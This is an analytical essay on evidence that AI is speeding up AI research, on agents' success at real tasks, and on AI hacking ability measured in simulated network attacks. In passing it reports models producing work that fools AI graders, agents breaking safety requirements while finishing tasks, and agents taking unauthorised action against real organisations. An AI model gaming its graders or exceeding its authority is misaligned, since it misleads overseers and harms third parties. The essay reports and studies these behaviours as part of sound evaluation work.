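The most detailed evidence about whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from inside Anthropic. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 key employees.

In an assessment published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and its team disagreed about how to read the evidence.

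The result went against METR's expectations. According to its report, a marked acceleration would be surprising because returns to research diminish and progress depends on growth in compute. Some other input would probably have to grow remarkably fast to overcome these constraints. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

The main published evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers the company's unreleased models. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

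| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR, AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR, overall judgment | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

The 95% interval makes the acceleration look more certain than it is, because it covers only random error within one analysis. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give estimates as low as 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration.

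### Acceleration or catching up

The lower figure for all developers suggests that some of the doubling is specific to Anthropic. Suppose the best models in the industry improve by 15 index points every year. A company that improves by 10 points one year and 19 the next has accelerated by a factor of 1.9, although the frontier has not accelerated. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up.

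This would also help explain why Epoch AI's index shows no acceleration among the best released models since late 2024. The two findings are also compatible because Epoch AI can test only released models, whereas METR's analysis includes several that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October 2026.

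A single model might also explain part of the break. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the difference between the two models' index scores into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, which would raise it from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to 87 hours for Mythos Preview. METR's tasks at the time were far too short to check that number.

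If Mythos Preview brought eight months of progress in two months, and growth was otherwise normal, the year to October 2026 contained about 18 months of progress. That would be 1.5 times the normal rate, a speedup equal to over half of the increase METR measured. An unusually successful training run could produce a one-time jump like this, and it would not mean that later models will improve faster.

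The later models are evidence against this explanation. If growth had returned to normal after the jump, including them should have lowered the estimated acceleration. Instead, Infobae reports that METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card because METR included newer, unreleased models. Zvi concedes that the public models alone could support a single jump, but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out. The unreleased models cover too few months to rule it out, but they do make it less likely that Mythos Preview explains the whole break.

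### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though it calls this number very uncertain. If the total pace has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, because other causes account for the remaining 20% of the increase. METR thinks other causes played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

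Nobody has compared Anthropic with an identical company that does not use AI, so METR had to infer AI's share. Ruling out faster growth in training compute still leaves other explanations, such as additional staff or a few unusually good ideas. METR had data on headcount and on which employees contributed to which advances, but readers can't check how it weighed this data because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

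Anthropic's own staff report far larger gains. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain from Claude Mythos 5.

METR considers these polls very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity is not the same as the pace of a whole company. But a 12-fold gain for individuals could be compatible with a doubling of the company's pace. Suppose that, in developing a new method, staff spend half the time working and the other half waiting for experiments. If they work 12 times as fast but the experiments take as long as before, the whole process is only 1.8 times as fast.

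METR had criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys before. In a May review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR judged the survey behind that conclusion too small and its questions too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

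Anthropic reported in September that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models, which is a reason for caution.

Even if the 26% is accurate, it can't explain a doubling by itself. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1.35 times as fast. Most of the gain would have to come from AI helping with work that people lead. Anthropic's staff described the gain to METR in the same way, though METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

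Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and could come close to automating all of it by the end of that year. But the share of work that AI leads can't exceed 100%, so its growth must eventually slow. The last tasks that need people could also be much harder to automate than the first 26%, and they would limit the overall speed-up.

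### What METR could not show

METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. If METR is right about experimental compute, this contradicts Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic model, at least for the coming year. But METR is not confident in the finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind the finding.

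The lack of a visible bottleneck is weaker evidence than it may seem. Bottlenecks often appear only when everything else has sped up. While people write code slowly, nobody notices that the company has the capacity to test only a few more ideas a week. Twelve months is also too short to rule out a slowdown from limits on chips, power or finance later in the decade.

METR found the doubling on tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and it acknowledges that the result may overstate the acceleration on broader, less clearly defined work. In AI research, this caveat matters more for choosing which questions to study than for jobs such as making code run faster, where success is easy to measure.

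METR also lists reasons why its estimate could be too low. Some growth rates seem to have increased further in recent months, more automation could add to the acceleration, and the AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

### How METR and Anthropic defend the report

METR acknowledges that its report does not make the evidence transparent and that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal. The full report is about 100 pages long, and the public version omits most of its key evidence. Even the people who saw that evidence could interpret much of it in several ways. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information from METR itself because it was too sensitive.

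There are still reasons to take METR's conclusion seriously. Anthropic could remove evidence, but METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say when they depended on something Anthropic had removed. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so wishful thinking probably doesn't explain the result.

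Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that he shares many of METR's conclusions but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about.

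Anthropic had earlier been more cautious, saying that a sustained doubling of its pace of progress had not been shown. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR reviewed the company's August risk report and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration at the time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further after reading the November report, writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

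Part of this disagreement comes from the word "sustained". A year of faster growth shows that a company has sped up, but it could come from a one-off boost. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands against its safety policy.

### Is the loop strong enough?

Naam argues that the feedback from AI to AI research is too weak to produce runaway progress, citing slow growth in the length of real research tasks that agents complete at OpenAI. This evidence does not refute METR's finding, because it concerns a different company and a different measure. However, it counts against the assumption, which a self-sustaining loop requires, that faster progress on benchmarks will carry over to research at the same rate.

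METR's own numbers are compatible with a weak feedback loop. If AI raised Anthropic's pace from 1.2 times the old rate to 2 times, it multiplied the pace by about 1.7. In the simple model of feedback, a loop whose elasticities multiply to 0.4 is enough to produce that increase, well short of the 1 needed for self-sustaining growth. The calculation assumes that METR's 80% is correct and that the loop has already had its full effect, which is doubtful when AI's share of the work is rising so quickly.

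Measurements over the next year or two should help show which of these possibilities is right. If AI gave research a one-off boost, Anthropic's pace should fall back towards the old rate as its researchers use up the easier ideas. If the loop is steady but weak, the pace should stay at around double the old rate for as long as compute keeps growing. If the loop is approaching the point of sustaining itself, the pace should keep rising, to three or four times the old rate, without faster growth in compute. The AECI can measure this only while it includes tasks hard enough for the newest models, and outsiders can follow it only if Anthropic keeps publishing scores for models it has not yet released.

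## Checking AI's work, and results outside tests

The effort of checking AI's work before anyone can use it, called the verification burden, can hold back output even while ability keeps growing exponentially. Evidence from real work therefore mainly helps show whether output is stalling, though some of it also helps show whether ability is growing as fast as tests suggest.

### How checking limits the gain

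Suppose a job takes ten hours, six to write something and four to check it and decide what to do. An AI system that writes ten times as fast cuts the six hours to 36 minutes. The whole job then takes 4 hours 36 minutes, which is about 2.2 times as fast. If the system becomes ten times faster again, the job still takes just over four hours. No system can make the job more than 2.5 times as fast while people spend four hours checking and deciding.

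If checking takes people five and a half hours instead of four because they didn't write the work, the job goes only 1.6 times as fast. If software takes over more than half of the original checking, the job goes 3.8 times as fast.

Failed attempts add to people's work. The table shows the average time per task if a person would need three hours to do it alone and has to do so whenever the agent fails. The average includes the time spent briefing the agent and checking its result.

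| Agent's success rate | With 20 minutes of briefing and checking | With 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2 h 39 min | 3 h 49 min |
| 46% | 1 h 57 min | 3 h 7 min |
| 90% | 38 min | 1 h 48 min |

When checking takes 90 minutes, an agent that succeeds 46% of the time wastes more time than it saves. AI ability can therefore double without increasing output, and a later improvement can produce a large gain quickly.

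The limit no longer applies if software can do the checking or if errors become rare enough to skip it. Skipping a check makes sense when the chance of an error times its cost is less than the cost of the check. If a check takes half an hour of an engineer's time, at a cost of $60, and an undetected error costs $6,000, the error rate has to be below 1%. If an undetected error costs $600, the rate only has to be below 10%.

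Agents that handle everyday office work are still far from a 1% failure rate. ShellBench, a test based on more than 10 million anonymised interactions with agents, covers errands involving email, calendars, receipts and bills. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks, according to a UA.News summary of TechCrunch's reporting. About a tenth of the attempts that produced the right result also broke a safety requirement, which a check of the result alone would have missed.

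Automated checking has already helped in programming. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, suggests that much of the recent advance came from tools such as code interpreters and verification, not from larger models. If an agent gets 20% of its tasks wrong and a checker catches 90% of those errors while accepting all the correct work, only 2.4% of the accepted work is wrong. If the checker catches only half of the errors, 11% of the accepted work is wrong.

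An AI checker may be least reliable when it matters most, because models can learn to produce work it rates highly. Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. If this one commentator's assessment of a new model is right, a company that replaced human reviewers with an AI grader would save time but might not get work it could use.

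### More code, but few more releases

Public records let researchers compare programming activity with output. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

The first two numbers would fit if writing code were only part of the job. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, a 30% rise in releases implies that coding had been about 36% of the work. The rest could be design, review, testing and coordination. This estimate is rough because 180% is the top of the range and more code doesn't always mean more progress on a product.

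The lack of extra downloads suggests a limit that faster checking wouldn't remove. Users need only so much new software, and a second program for the same purpose may mostly take users from the first. But downloads are an imperfect measure, because they don't include software that companies write for themselves or improvements to programs people already have.

Studies that time individual developers have become harder to run. METR, which has used such studies to estimate how much AI speeds up programming, reports that many developers now have agents working on several tasks at once. Suppose a developer used to finish one task in six hours and now finishes four in that time by running them in parallel. Each task still takes six hours, so comparing those times would show no speed-up, although output had quadrupled. Counting finished work avoids this problem, but only if someone also judges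 its quality.

### What agents complete inside OpenAI

OpenAI's November report covers real work that the company's own researchers give to agents. It estimates that between March and October 2026, the agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Success varied widely by type of work. The figures below come from OpenAI, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT.

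| Type of work | Completed by agents |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

Some of these categories are broad and others are narrow, so they can overlap. Ease of checking doesn't fully explain the ranking. The code that serves models to users is at the bottom, even though code is supposed to be easy to check. Perhaps it ranks low because it has to work with a large system that the agent didn't build.

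In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at each task, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the outcome were uncertain for 20 out of 100 tasks, and agents succeeded at 46% of the other 80, the true success rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. The classifier would also inflate the reported rate if it accepted work that only looked finished. TechRadar reports that apparently completed assignments at OpenAI can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

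According to the September report, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. The November figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own, so the two sets of success rates aren't directly comparable.

OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). If researchers have learned which tasks agents are good at, success rates will rise even if the agents stay the same. But the September report found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level work over time, which would hide some of the agents' improvement.

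Researchers evidently find the agents valuable despite the failures. In a survey of 101 employees, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents for three months. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. An agent that fails half the time can still be worth having if its failures are easy to spot. But these answers don't measure how much more research gets done with the agents.

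The amount of work agents do has grown much faster than any measure of OpenAI's progress. In October, agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May. The iXBT article reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the frontier since late 2024, though the two calculations cover different models and periods.

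Most of the increase in agent work is too recent to have affected those scores, because a new method takes months to reach a finished model. Agents may also be doing work that nobody would have paid a person to do. If so, a full day of an agent's time is worth much less than a day of a researcher's. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

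### Naam's comparison

Naam uses the data from OpenAI, and similar data that Google published for its Gemini 4 Argon model, to challenge forecasts based on METR's time horizon. He converts the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into hours on METR's scale to estimate the length of tasks they should be able to complete 80% of the time. He then compares this estimate with the length of real tasks that agents inside the two companies complete 80% of the time.

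| Comparison at 80% success | Ratio to OpenAI's horizon | Ratio to Google's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Index converted to hours, same models | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Index converted to hours, best model on 1 September 2026 | 133 | 177 |

*AI 2027*, by researchers at the AI Futures Project, forecasts very rapid progress. The last row compares the companies' data with a converted horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam's ratios therefore imply that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success on tasks of about 12 minutes, and agents at Google on tasks of about 9 minutes.

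The ratio of 133 is too uncertain to rely on. METR's 50% horizons for recent models have been 5 to 14 times as long as their 80% horizons, so an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would imply a 50% horizon of 130 to 370 hours. That is much longer than both the 30-hour tasks on which METR based its earlier estimates and the working week that Faisal reports for the best models on METR's new tasks. If that week is a 50% horizon, the 80% horizon is 3 to 8 hours, which is 14 to 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

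Errors in the conversion matter less for the 33-fold ratio. Each doubling corresponds to four or five index points, so the conversion would have to be off by 20 to 25 points to explain the ratio, which is about the whole gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A five-point error would change the ratio by only about a factor of two.

Part of the gap may come from METR's 80% horizons, which Moss considers about ten times too long. If Naam's converted horizons are also too long by that factor, the gap shrinks from 33-fold to about threefold, and most of the error comes from the 80% figures rather than from treating tests as a guide to real work.

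Another difference between the two measures is that METR times people who are new to a project, whereas OpenAI's estimates may reflect how long its own researchers would need. If newcomers take three times as long as insiders, that alone would account for a threefold gap.

### Impossible tasks and other objections

Naam also discusses three criticisms: that the index might not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he studied, and that some of the tasks are impossible.

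Impossible tasks can shorten the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. In real work, a task may be impossible because the agent lacks a password or a file, or because the person who set the task described it wrongly. Suppose 15% of tasks are impossible, whatever their length. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, an agent then has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones. With a success curve about as steep as METR's for Claude Opus 4.5, this makes the 80% horizon ten times shorter, but the 50% horizon only 1.8 times shorter. If a fifth of tasks were impossible, no agent could exceed 80% success, even on the shortest ones.

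Employers should still care how an agent handles impossible tasks. A good colleague asks for the missing file or notices that the request makes no sense, and an agent that wastes a day on the task instead is less useful. But METR measures whether an agent can do the work when given proper instructions, and these failures are weak evidence of that.

Comparing horizons at 50% success avoids most of this problem. Agents at OpenAI completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so their 50% horizon was probably a little over two hours. If the best models have a 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks, the gap is about 18-fold, or 10-fold if 15% of tasks are assumed to be impossible. A weaker version of Naam's claim about the level therefore still holds. The models handle much longer tasks on METR's tests than in OpenAI's daily work, though perhaps not 33 times longer.

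Anthropic would have to be about 20 months ahead to explain a 33-fold gap, and there is no sign of such a lead in the public models. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra matches Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic could still be better at giving its agents the information and tools they need, but it has not published comparable data on real tasks. Naam calls this irresponsible and urges the company to follow OpenAI's example.

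Large gaps between kinds of work are also not new. In a note on the limitations of the time horizon, METR (2026) reports that horizons were similar in mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight, partly because the models perceive images poorly. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Naam's numbers place everyday AI research between these extremes. They show that no single horizon applies to all work, as METR's note also acknowledges, but not that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

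The same note gives a reason for caution in converting hours into economic value. On SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's test based on paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not correlate with how often models succeeded at it. Price should roughly track the hours an engineer needs, so METR's method would not have worked on those jobs. The note's author had no explanation for this result.

### Whether real work is falling behind

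At four months per doubling, a constant 18-fold gap would push forecast dates back by only about 17 months. A constant share of impossible tasks, even a large one, also changes the level but not the growth rate. Naam's claim that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew more slowly than METR's trend therefore matters more than the size of the gap.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check over a slightly longer period. The check treats the two groups of tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, and draws a success curve like METR's through the two rates for each month.

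| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1 h 34 min | 5 h 40 min | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios, and the slow growth at 80% success agrees with his claim. But at 35% success, the length of real tasks grew about as fast as METR's horizons. Agents at OpenAI became much more likely to complete long tasks, while their reliability on short ones seems to have barely improved.

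The last row is very fragile, because it extends a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of several minutes. If agents had completed 15% of the longer tasks in March instead of 13%, the doubling time at 80% success would be 4.5 months instead of 19. An error of two percentage points is plausible when an AI classifier decides what counts as success. METR's data showed a similar apparent stall in 80% horizons during 2025, which may have been mostly noise.

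The 35% and 50% rows are more reliable because they lie within or near the range of the data. The 50% horizon at OpenAI doubles every five months, compared with a reported 3.6 months for METR's new tasks. If both rates continued, the gap between tests and real work would nearly double every year, as Naam expects, but the horizon on real work would still grow exponentially, reaching 40 hours on OpenAI's research tasks in about 21 months.

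Much more depends on the 80% rate. Starting from 16 minutes, agents would need three years to reach a working week if the doubling time is five months, and more than 11 years if it is 19 months. The doubling time matters more for output than the exact size of today's gap, because an employer can't leave an agent unsupervised if it fails half the time. OpenAI could narrow the range considerably by publishing monthly success rates, judged by people, on a fixed set of short tasks.

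The way METR chooses tasks is a reason to expect its trend to outpace AI progress on real work. According to the January note, METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly creates tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. Tasks that nobody expects models to do soon are less likely to be included. Ordinary work includes these tasks too, and they become a larger share of what remains as agents take over the rest.

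### Tasks that need judgment

METR has begun to measure how well AI does work that no program can check. In the update by Kinniment and colleagues, models designed AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, Newsroom America reports. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for his scepticism about AI forecasts, welcomed METR's more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

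These results show that performance is low, but they can't yet show how fast it is improving. A score of zero stays at zero until a model produces its first useful design, even if its designs improve a lot before then. Suppose an evaluation has to meet five independent requirements to be useful. A model that meets each requirement 50% of the time produces a useful design 3% of the time. If it meets each one 80% of the time, its success rate is 33%, and at 90% it is 59%. Rating each requirement separately would make early progress visible before the overall score rises above zero.

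Measuring judgment also requires agreement about what good judgment is. Anthropic's TASTE test measures how well models judge AI safety research. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that once a shortcut is removed, scores decline over time, especially for OpenAI's models, and eventually fall below chance. Random guessing would score at chance, so a lower score means a model systematically picks answers that the test counts as wrong. This suggests that newer models' judgments differ from those of the people who wrote the answers. Zvi also mentions that the models may have a different research philosophy. The decline is therefore poor evidence that judgment is getting worse.

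AI still does consistently better on work that can be checked. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents inside AI companies that completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. Progress on these projects was easy to verify, as in rebuilding existing programs, finding security flaws and making code faster. The same agents were much weaker when they needed strategic judgment or had to anticipate an adversary. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled covers only well-specified tasks.

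At OpenAI, people still supply most of the ideas. According to Infobae, the researchers who worked on pre-training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, said people came up with all of its central ideas and models helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

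These accounts come from a few interviews, and people are often poor judges of where their ideas came from. But the accounts describe a contribution that success rates on delegated tasks would not measure, because an agent can make a valuable suggestion for a project it could not have carried out. Checking the suggestion also takes little extra work when the researcher was going to run the experiment anyway. Agents could therefore start to improve the choice of research directions well before anyone trusts them to choose alone.

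## The rapid gains in cybersecurity

Hacking is one of the easiest kinds of work to check, because an attack on a test system either succeeds or fails. In April 2026, two new models were much better at hacking than expected from earlier trends. AI ability in general may have begun to grow faster, or the faster growth may be limited to hacking.

### The length of hacking tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures hacking ability with self-contained tasks. A typical task requires the model to find a weakness in a system, exploit it and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, that a program can recognise. Human experts completed over a third of the tasks while being timed. For the rest, AISI relies on expert estimates of how long they would take.

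AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) tracks the length of task that models complete 80% of the time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. That length was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length for the best models was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, or 5.9-fold growth a year. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

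Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. AISI wrote in May that it was too early to tell whether they marked the start of a new, faster trend. Its tasks were also too easy to show how far ahead the two models were. Only six take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

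Two independent studies found similar growth rates. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applies METR's method to five sets of tasks that take people between half a second and 25 hours. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a later study, in which the firm Lyptus Research used 291 tasks and worked with ten security professionals.

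| Estimate | Period | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | Past five years | 50% | 5 months | 5.3-fold |
| AISI, November 2025 | Up to November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |

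The studies agree much less about the length of task that models can do at a given date. Peters found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take humans six minutes. With a doubling time of five months, that length would have grown to about 18 minutes by February 2026, but Lyptus Research measured about three hours for that month's best models. Some of the tenfold gap may come from Peters' methods. In *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Peters acknowledges that each model had only one attempt at each task and that the data on how long the tasks take humans were weak.

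Estimates of the doubling time also depend on the period they cover. Lyptus Research estimates a much longer doubling time when it includes the years before 2024, so a different starting date may explain part of the drop in AISI's estimate from 8 months to 4.7.

### Larger budgets make the trend steeper

The limit of 2.5 million tokens holds back new models more than old ones. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared results with limits of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger limit. If task length doubles every 4.7 months with the smaller limit, a 60% steeper trend means doubling every 2.9 months, or 17-fold growth in a year.

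For the best models, the larger limit raised the task length from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task takes 12 hours. Lyptus Research saw a similar effect at 50% success, where GPT-5.3 Codex went from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when its budget rose from two million tokens to ten million.

AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a person needs. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a week-long task billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. If evaluators never raised the limit and models didn't become able to use fewer tokens, measured task lengths would level off while ability kept growing, which would be another form of saturation. However, models have started to use fewer tokens. Mythos Preview finished tasks that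 take people 8 to 12 hours within 2.5 million tokens, far fewer than AISI's rule of thumb would imply.

### A simulated attack on a company

Real attacks usually involve many steps, so AISI also built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

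AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in April 2026. In May, AISI published results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview.

| Model | Average steps completed | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 |
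| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 of 10 |

The newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly complete "The Last Ones", so that simulation will soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models.

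Progress looks more abrupt when measured by completed attacks than by steps. Between Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview, completed attacks rose from zero to three in ten attempts, while the average number of steps completed rose by about a third. Ten attempts is also a very small sample. The first version of Mythos Preview succeeded three times and the second six times, but if the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time.

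The token budget matters here as well. No model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluation that stopped at 10 million would have found no completed attacks. The first version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million. Even a budget that large costs little compared with human labor. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at about $85 for Opus 4.6. Twenty hours of an engineer's time would cost $2,400 at the $120 an hour that Ord assumed, although Opus 4.6 never finished the job.

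The simulation is easier than an attack on a well-defended company. It has no human or automated defenders, lacks common security tools, and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) shows how much defenders can limit AI attackers. Without defenders, the attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time, depending on the network. When Claude Opus 4.6 defended a simulated military network, the attacker took over none of its 15 machines. On a business network, the same defender tripled the time the attacker needed and reduced the number of captured machines by 45%. If defenders improve as fast as attackers, hacking ability could keep growing exponentially without a matching rise in successful attacks. Still, the risk is not confined to simulations,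 since AISI reports that AI agents have taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

### A jump or a steeper slope

On a logarithmic chart, a one-time jump moves the trend line up without changing its slope, whereas faster growth makes the line steeper. One way to tell them apart is to track how many months ahead of the old trend each new model is:

lead after t months = L + (g − 1) · t

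L is the lead at the time of the break, and g is the new rate of progress divided by the old one. After a one-time jump, g is 1 and the lead stays the same. If progress has become twice as fast, g is 2 and the lead grows by a month every month. If progress pauses after the jump, g is 0 and the old trend catches up after L months.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates the initial lead by combining about 15 hacking benchmarks into an index, using a variant of the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Both models date from April, so their leads show the size of the break from the trend but are little evidence of how fast capabilities improved afterward.

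A larger acceleration in progress would take fewer later models to detect. Suppose a new frontier model appears every two months and random error typically shifts its measured lead by two months, which is within the range that Epoch AI's intervals imply. If progress has doubled in speed, four later models over eight months would give about a 90% chance of detecting the change. If progress is only 50% faster, the same chance would require seven models over 14 months. These estimates assume that the old trend is known exactly and that the tests are hard enough for every new model.

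The evidence from later models is mixed. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5, released in June, is only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks, it scored 36.7%, compared with 29.2% for the earlier model. Two months of progress at the old rate could produce a gain of that size, so the result is consistent with a one-time jump.

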